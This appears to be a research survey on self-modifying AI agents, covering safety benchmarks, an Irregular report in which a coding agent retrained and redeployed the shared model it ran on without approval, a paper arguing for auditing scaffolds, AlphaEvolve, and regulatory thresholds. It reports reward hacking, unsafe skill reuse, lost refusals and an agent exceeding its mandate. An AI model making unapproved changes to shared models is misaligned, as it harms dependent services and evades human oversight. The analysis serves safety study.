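Research from 2026 mostly supports the finding that self-modification can make agents less safe. *SEABench* (2026) compared self-modifying agents with unmodified ones, using three models. The self-modifying agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unmodified ones had 833 in the same number (24%). Self-modification therefore made an existing problem worse, but by less than the most dramatic of Shao and colleagues' figures suggest. The benchmark's researchers caution that the failures they found may not be representative of everything such agents do.

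*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) is about agents that save their own skills. An agent may finish a task by unsafe means, count it as a success and store the method for next time. Voyager checks only whether a program achieved its task, so it would let such a skill through. The researchers built a defence called SafeEvolve that stops these skills from spreading, and a variant that keeps the agent nearly as useful as one with no defence. This is a more hopeful result than the prompts produced in 2025. The researchers conclude that protection has to cover a skill's whole life, from writing to reuse.

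*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) reports worse results for prompts. Reward hacking and unsafe reuse of tools persisted, and safety reminders gave "only superficial protection". However, the report also found that agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not necessarily become less safe. So not all experience is harmful, and a record of ratings that reward bad decisions is probably much worse for an agent than casual conversation.

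### An agent that replaced its own model

In all these experiments, someone had set up the agent to learn or improve itself. A September 2026 report from the security lab Irregular, *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, describes a coding agent that changed its own model during an ordinary repair job.

The agent and an application in the same system ran on the same open-weights model, which anyone can download, run and train further. Many organisations now run such models on their own machines, and using one model for several purposes saves money. The application was meant to translate plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular invented for the experiment. The model had never seen kelp, and the application got 0% of the test queries right.

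Irregular's researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training or replacing a model. The agent had access to the application's code, some tests, and the weights of the model that both it and the application used, as well as software for training the model and the means to deploy a new version. It traced the errors to the model, fine-tuned it and installed the result. From then on, the application and every new instance of the coding agent ran on the altered weights.

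Irregular's summary describes the frequency of this behavior only in relative terms. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at it, but they were less reliable at carrying out the whole update.

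The agent had an outcome to achieve and no instruction about which parts of the system it was allowed to change. It need not have wanted a different version of itself. Fine-tuning is a reasonable way to teach a model an unfamiliar language, and a human engineer might have suggested it too, but would probably have asked before replacing a model that other services depended on.

In a further experiment by Irregular, the model absorbed sensitive information during such an update and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In another, the agent's training removed a refusal the model had learned earlier, much as Absolute-Zero's puzzles did. Because the services shared one model, both changes reached all of them. For example, if the bookkeeping pipeline shared its model with a company's public chatbot, an agent might retrain the model on old invoices to stop it misreading them, and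 the chatbot might then quote a customer's bank details to a stranger.

Irregular concludes that permission to train a model and permission to deploy one can each be legitimate, but that an agent with both can make lasting changes that nobody separately approved. An agent that maintains one application seldom needs permission to replace the model that all the applications use. Irregular's researchers want organisations to decide explicitly whether a job may include changing the model, and to evaluate and approve any new version before it is used. They add that the decision about permission is especially important because the full effects of training are hard to determine.

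## The ceiling on repeated self-revision and the proposal to audit scaffolds

A company that retests an AI system only when its model's weights change would have caught Irregular's agent, which installed a retrained model, but not SE-Agent, which refused far fewer malware requests once it was reading its own notes on fixing bugs. Those notes are part of the scaffold, so adding them did not change the weights. In September 2026, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin argued in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that checking only the weights also reveals too little about how far a self-revising agent can improve. (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights.) Their mathematics is short and hard to dispute, but they combine it with a hypothesis that they have not tested about real agents.

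### Fixed tools and new tools

Suppose an agent revises some software in rounds, and V measures the software's quality. If round t adds ηₜ on average, the gains cannot add up to more than the room left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

V₀ is the starting quality and B is the best quality the agent can reach. Endless gains can stay under a fixed limit only if they shrink towards zero. Quality can keep rising by at least some fixed amount each round only if B keeps rising too.

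B depends on which changes the agent can make. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, the agent's tools let it fix 64 of them, and in each round it fixes half of the bugs still within reach. In the last column of the table, the agent writes a new tool after round 3 that brings 24 more bugs within reach.

| Round | Bugs fixed with the same tools | Bugs fixed with a new tool after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
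| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Total so far | 63 | 84 |
| Limit | 64 | 88 |

The new tool makes the gain jump in round 4, although the weights haven't changed. Then the gains shrink again. To prevent that, the agent would have to keep finding tools that let it handle bugs it couldn't handle before.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the example of an agent stuck on a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The agent can't tell whether a repair worked. If it writes a small script that isolates the problem, it can check repairs in every later round instead of guessing.

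They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to the workshop. A sharper tool lets the same hands do more, but no change to the workshop makes the hands more dexterous. They therefore assume that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes an agent can reach, and that frozen weights still limit the agent to the best quality possible with any scaffold the model could build. If both assumptions hold, improvement must eventually level off, but the agent won't necessarily behave steadily until then.

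Nobody has measured either assumption, and the final limit might be so high that it offers little reassurance. The limit also disappears if the scaffold can change the weights, as in SEAL. The proof also requires a score with a maximum, such as the percentage of tests passed, and some scores, such as transactions per second, have no obvious maximum.

*SIA* (2026) offers some evidence of a limit to what scaffold changes can achieve. Its system can edit both the scaffold and the weights. One task was to write a fast graphics-processor program for a step in predicting protein structures. Updating the weights cut the program's running time by 91.9% from the best result that scaffold changes alone had produced. However, that result came from only one search over scaffolds, and a better search might have gone further.

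### Boosting

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues drew their argument from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak predictors, each only a little better than guessing, into a strong one. Suppose a company wants to predict which of ten invoices are fraudulent, and its first rule gets eight right. AdaBoost, the classic version of boosting, doubles the weight of the two invoices the rule got wrong and halves the weight of the other eight, so the two mistakes count as much as the eight successes together. A second rule that makes the same two mistakes can do no better than a coin toss under these weights, so the second rule must get at least one of them right to be useful. The final prediction is a vote of all the rules, in which the more accurate ones count for more.

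If every rule beats a coin toss by at least γ under the weights of its round, the share of mistakes on the training examples after T rounds is at most

e^(−2γ²T)

With γ = 0.1, 150 rounds bring it down to about 5%.

Like boosting, a coding agent that revises a draft spends each round on what earlier rounds left wrong. But the agent overwrites each draft, whereas boosting keeps every predictor and lets them all vote, so boosting's guarantees don't apply to such agents. The researchers acknowledge this, and their argument about the ceiling doesn't rely on boosting. They suggest building a scaffold that keeps every attempt, concentrates on the tasks still failing and uses agents that make different mistakes. They don't know of anyone who has built one.

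Even that scaffold would run out of room if it kept consulting the same agents. Suppose the best possible combination of them still gets a share ε₀ of the tasks wrong. Then they can all keep beating a coin toss by γ for at most

T = ln(1/ε₀) / (2γ²)

rounds. With ε₀ = 10% and γ = 0.1, that is 115 rounds, however much computation the company is willing to buy.

### Thirty agents that failed together

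The researchers measured how much agents' mistakes differ on 55 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. They used mini-swe-agent with two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In later rounds, each agent saw nothing from its previous attempt, only its previous patch, or the patch and the tests that still failed. Two models, three kinds of feedback and five repeats make 30 agents. Each attempted all 55 bugs, for a total of 1,650 runs.

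On some bugs, all 30 agents failed. At least half of the agents failed on 23 of the 55 bugs (42%), so a majority vote would fail on those too, counting a tie as a failure. The average agent failed on only 35.6% of the bugs, though the difference could be due to chance.

The 42% makes voting look worse than it is, because half of the voters used the weaker model. If all 15 Haiku agents fail on a bug, the vote is at best a tie, even if all 15 Sonnet agents succeed. Among the Sonnet agents alone, the vote failed on eight bugs (14.5%), and the average Sonnet agent failed on 14.7%.

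So voting did no harm, but it gave almost no benefit either. If each Sonnet agent failed on a random 14.7% of bugs, independently of the others, a majority of the 15 would fail on about one bug in 2,000. Instead they mostly failed on the same bugs, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

This was an easy test for agents to fail. They all used models from one company, at a temperature of 0.25, which leaves little randomness in their answers. The type of feedback made no detectable difference. Agents built on models from different companies might make more varied mistakes, but the researchers haven't tried this.

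They also prove that choosing the best of several agents' answers can reach the best single agent's ceiling but not exceed it. They define the ceiling as the highest quality an agent can reach on any task, so the result doesn't apply to the number of tasks solved. If one agent can fix only the first of two bugs and another only the second, choosing the best answer to each fixes both. This requires a way to recognise a correct repair, such as a good set of tests. An agent that has one can therefore gain more from extra attempts than the voting results suggest.

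### Shrinking gains, with and without AI

The gains from revision shrank with each round in this experiment. Sonnet's first revision raised the average share of tests passed by 15.6 percentage points, its second by 6.8 and its third by 2.9. For Haiku, the gains were 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3 points.

Part of the fall in the average gain can be explained without a ceiling, because the average includes bugs that the agents had already fixed, which add zero. At the first revision, 113 of Sonnet's 275 attempts still had room to improve, and by the third only 49 did. Among attempts with room to improve, the average gain still fell from about 38 points to 16, but the remaining bugs were probably harder. The agents also stopped as soon as they fixed a bug, so nobody knows how more revisions would have affected those repairs.

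The researchers then looked at 401 real sessions of programming with AI at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the commits got smaller as the session went on. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI coding tools show the same pattern. People also tend to make the big changes first and tidy up afterwards, so the pattern is weak evidence of how much an AI agent can achieve.

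One prediction specific to the theory also failed. A more capable model should be able to reach more, so the researchers expected more of the code written in its sessions to be kept. The share kept was no higher for Opus, Anthropic's larger model, than for Sonnet. The researchers think their measure was too crude, which is plausible because Sonnet had clearly beaten Haiku on the benchmark. Developers may also have given Opus harder work.

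### The experiment they propose

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose giving the same model four scaffolds in turn to test whether new tools increase what an agent can do. They did not run this experiment.

1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search the code.
4. It can also write tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every scaffold would get the same tasks, and the agent would complete every round even after a repair passes the tests. The researchers would record the gain in each round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks that at least one of many attempts solves.

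Coverage matters because a scaffold can raise a score either by making an agent more reliable on problems it can already solve or by enabling it to solve new ones. If an agent has a 5% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed 92% of the time. A scaffold that raises the chance to 50% produces a fix in fewer attempts, but the agent could already fix the bug without it. If the chance was zero before, the scaffold has added a new ability.

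If the hypothesis is right, coverage should level off under each of the first three scaffolds, and the plateau should be higher where the added tools expand what the agent can do. The plateau could rise during a run only under the fourth scaffold. If all four scaffolds reached the same coverage, rewriting these scaffolds would not expand what an agent can do, and an audit of the model alone would miss nothing on those tasks.

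Existing results don't settle the question. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose with frozen weights, but its first agent might have solved many of the same tasks if it had made enough attempts. Live-SWE-agent resembles the fourth scaffold, and its scores are open to the same doubt. The researchers point to an experiment by Xue and Yang (2026) in which a model designed its own improvement process while it worked. This beat processes people had laid out in advance when the model was strong, but did worse than them when the model was of medium strength. That fits the idea that the model limits how much scaffold changes can help, which STOP's results with weaker models also support.

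### Whether gains build on each other

A rising limit would matter most if each improvement made the next one easier to find. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen et al., 2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. The hyperagents' transfer of editing skill is one example. According to the survey, existing studies don't establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

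*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes comparing the full system with two restricted versions, which would provide better evidence. One version keeps the original improver while the rest of the system gets better, and the other uses the current improver without what it learned from earlier repairs. If the full system doesn't beat these versions on the same budget, its gains aren't building on each other as its developers suppose.

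The best-known industrial case is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind. A person describes a problem and supplies a starting program and a way to score solutions. Gemini models then propose changes, software scores the new programs, and a database keeps promising ones for later prompts. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the agent found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. The multiplication became 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% for the models AlphaEvolve itself runs on.

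The two figures imply that the multiplication had taken up only about 5% of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve made it infinitely fast, training would be only about 5% shorter. Other parts of training can improve too, and if each new generation of Gemini found another 1%, training would take about 10% less time after ten generations. But those savings would accumulate at a steady rate, and improvement would accelerate only if newer models found savings that older ones could not.

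The time saved for engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind says optimising this kind of code used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, says the company regularly uses the agent to design its next AI chips. The agent also found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a task that had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. It also doesn't compare an older Gemini with a newer one on the same problem, as a test of compounding would need to do.

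AlphaEvolve also still depends on a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use it for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the goals so that the agent would produce valid solutions. AlphaEvolve can improve a program quickly once someone has defined what "better" means, but defining it can be slow.

Other companies give their models a larger part in AI research. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction, under human supervision. In the same article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says attempts to have AI train new AI have so far brought minor improvements.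 Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to bigger leaps.

### Two rules and what triggers them

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI already test models with good scaffolds, but they criticize when companies test. Companies mostly repeat their tests after events in training, so a scaffold that improves between two tests may not prompt a new one. OpenAI's policy is a partial exception, since it also covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability.

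The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other things. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the figure as a presumption. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

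A scaffold search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's involves no training, so it can't reach this threshold however much the agent improves. The criticism is correct on this point, but the threshold would also miss most changes to weights. Fan and colleagues' self-rewriting, for example, changes weights without any training, and fine-tuning that weakens a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the original computation. A rule triggered by any retraining would be much stricter than this one.

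The threshold determines who has a provider's duties and isn't meant to trigger an audit. A company that crosses it has to document only its own modification. The threshold doesn't apply to the company that made the model. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, later development by the original provider never creates a new model, because it belongs to the same model's life cycle. If that model poses a systemic risk, its provider already has to assess and reduce the risk. The European Commission says that its guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

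Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its threshold for AI-accelerated research as the point at which AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April 2026, the company clarified that this means doubling the overall pace at which AI capabilities advance, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. The threshold doesn't depend on whether the extra speed comes from new weights or a better scaffold, so the criticism doesn't apply to it.

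In November 2026, Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so it didn't have to wait for a particular training run. But a measure of a whole company's research is too broad to detect what a single agent does, such as a customer's bookkeeping agent writing itself new tools.

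### The case against auditing scaffolds

Scaffolds change far more often than models. Live-SWE-agent wrote about 3.3 tools per problem in one experiment. At that rate, it would write about 1,650 tools for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. No person could review them all, and most are no more dangerous than a file search.

Testing is expensive too. Measuring coverage on 55 tasks with 20 attempts each takes 1,100 runs. At Live-SWE-agent's $0.68 per problem, those runs would cost about $750 for one version of a scaffold. Testing all 41 working agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run would cost about $31,000, more than the $22,000 search itself. Coverage also reflects only what an agent managed in those attempts, so it can miss abilities that appear on the next try.

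Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that they have no way to pick out the important changes so that an auditor could test only those. Writing a test is ordinary reasoning about code, but running it can let an agent check repairs it couldn't check before, which counts as a new tool in their sense. They also accept that their criterion will raise false alarms, because an agent can keep adding tools while its gains shrink to nothing.

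The money may be better spent on changing the model. In their own experiment, replacing Haiku with Sonnet raised the share of bugs solved from less than half to more than 85%, while changing the feedback had no detectable effect. A bug counted as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed.

An audit that looks only for growing abilities would also miss some of the worst changes. A model that can already write malware needs no new ability to start refusing less often, as SE-Agent did. Shao and colleagues' results are therefore a better reason to test modified scaffolds than the ceiling is, and they support a different kind of test. The fixed set of safety tests that Shao and colleagues recommend takes much less computation than measuring coverage.

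Keeping a record of changes takes even less work. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point to Inspect, testing software from the UK AI Security Institute, which stores an agent's starting tools and settings as files with version numbers. Inspect doesn't track whether the agent extends its own tools during a task. A program outside the agent's control could log those additions and require a test before any tool with new permissions carries over to the next task.

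Since changes to a scaffold are easy to undo, a company could also let an agent make them freely, test it once a week and restore the last good version if it fails. This would work for an agent that only drafts reports. If the agent also pays invoices, restoring last week's code won't recover any money the agent has sent to the wrong supplier.
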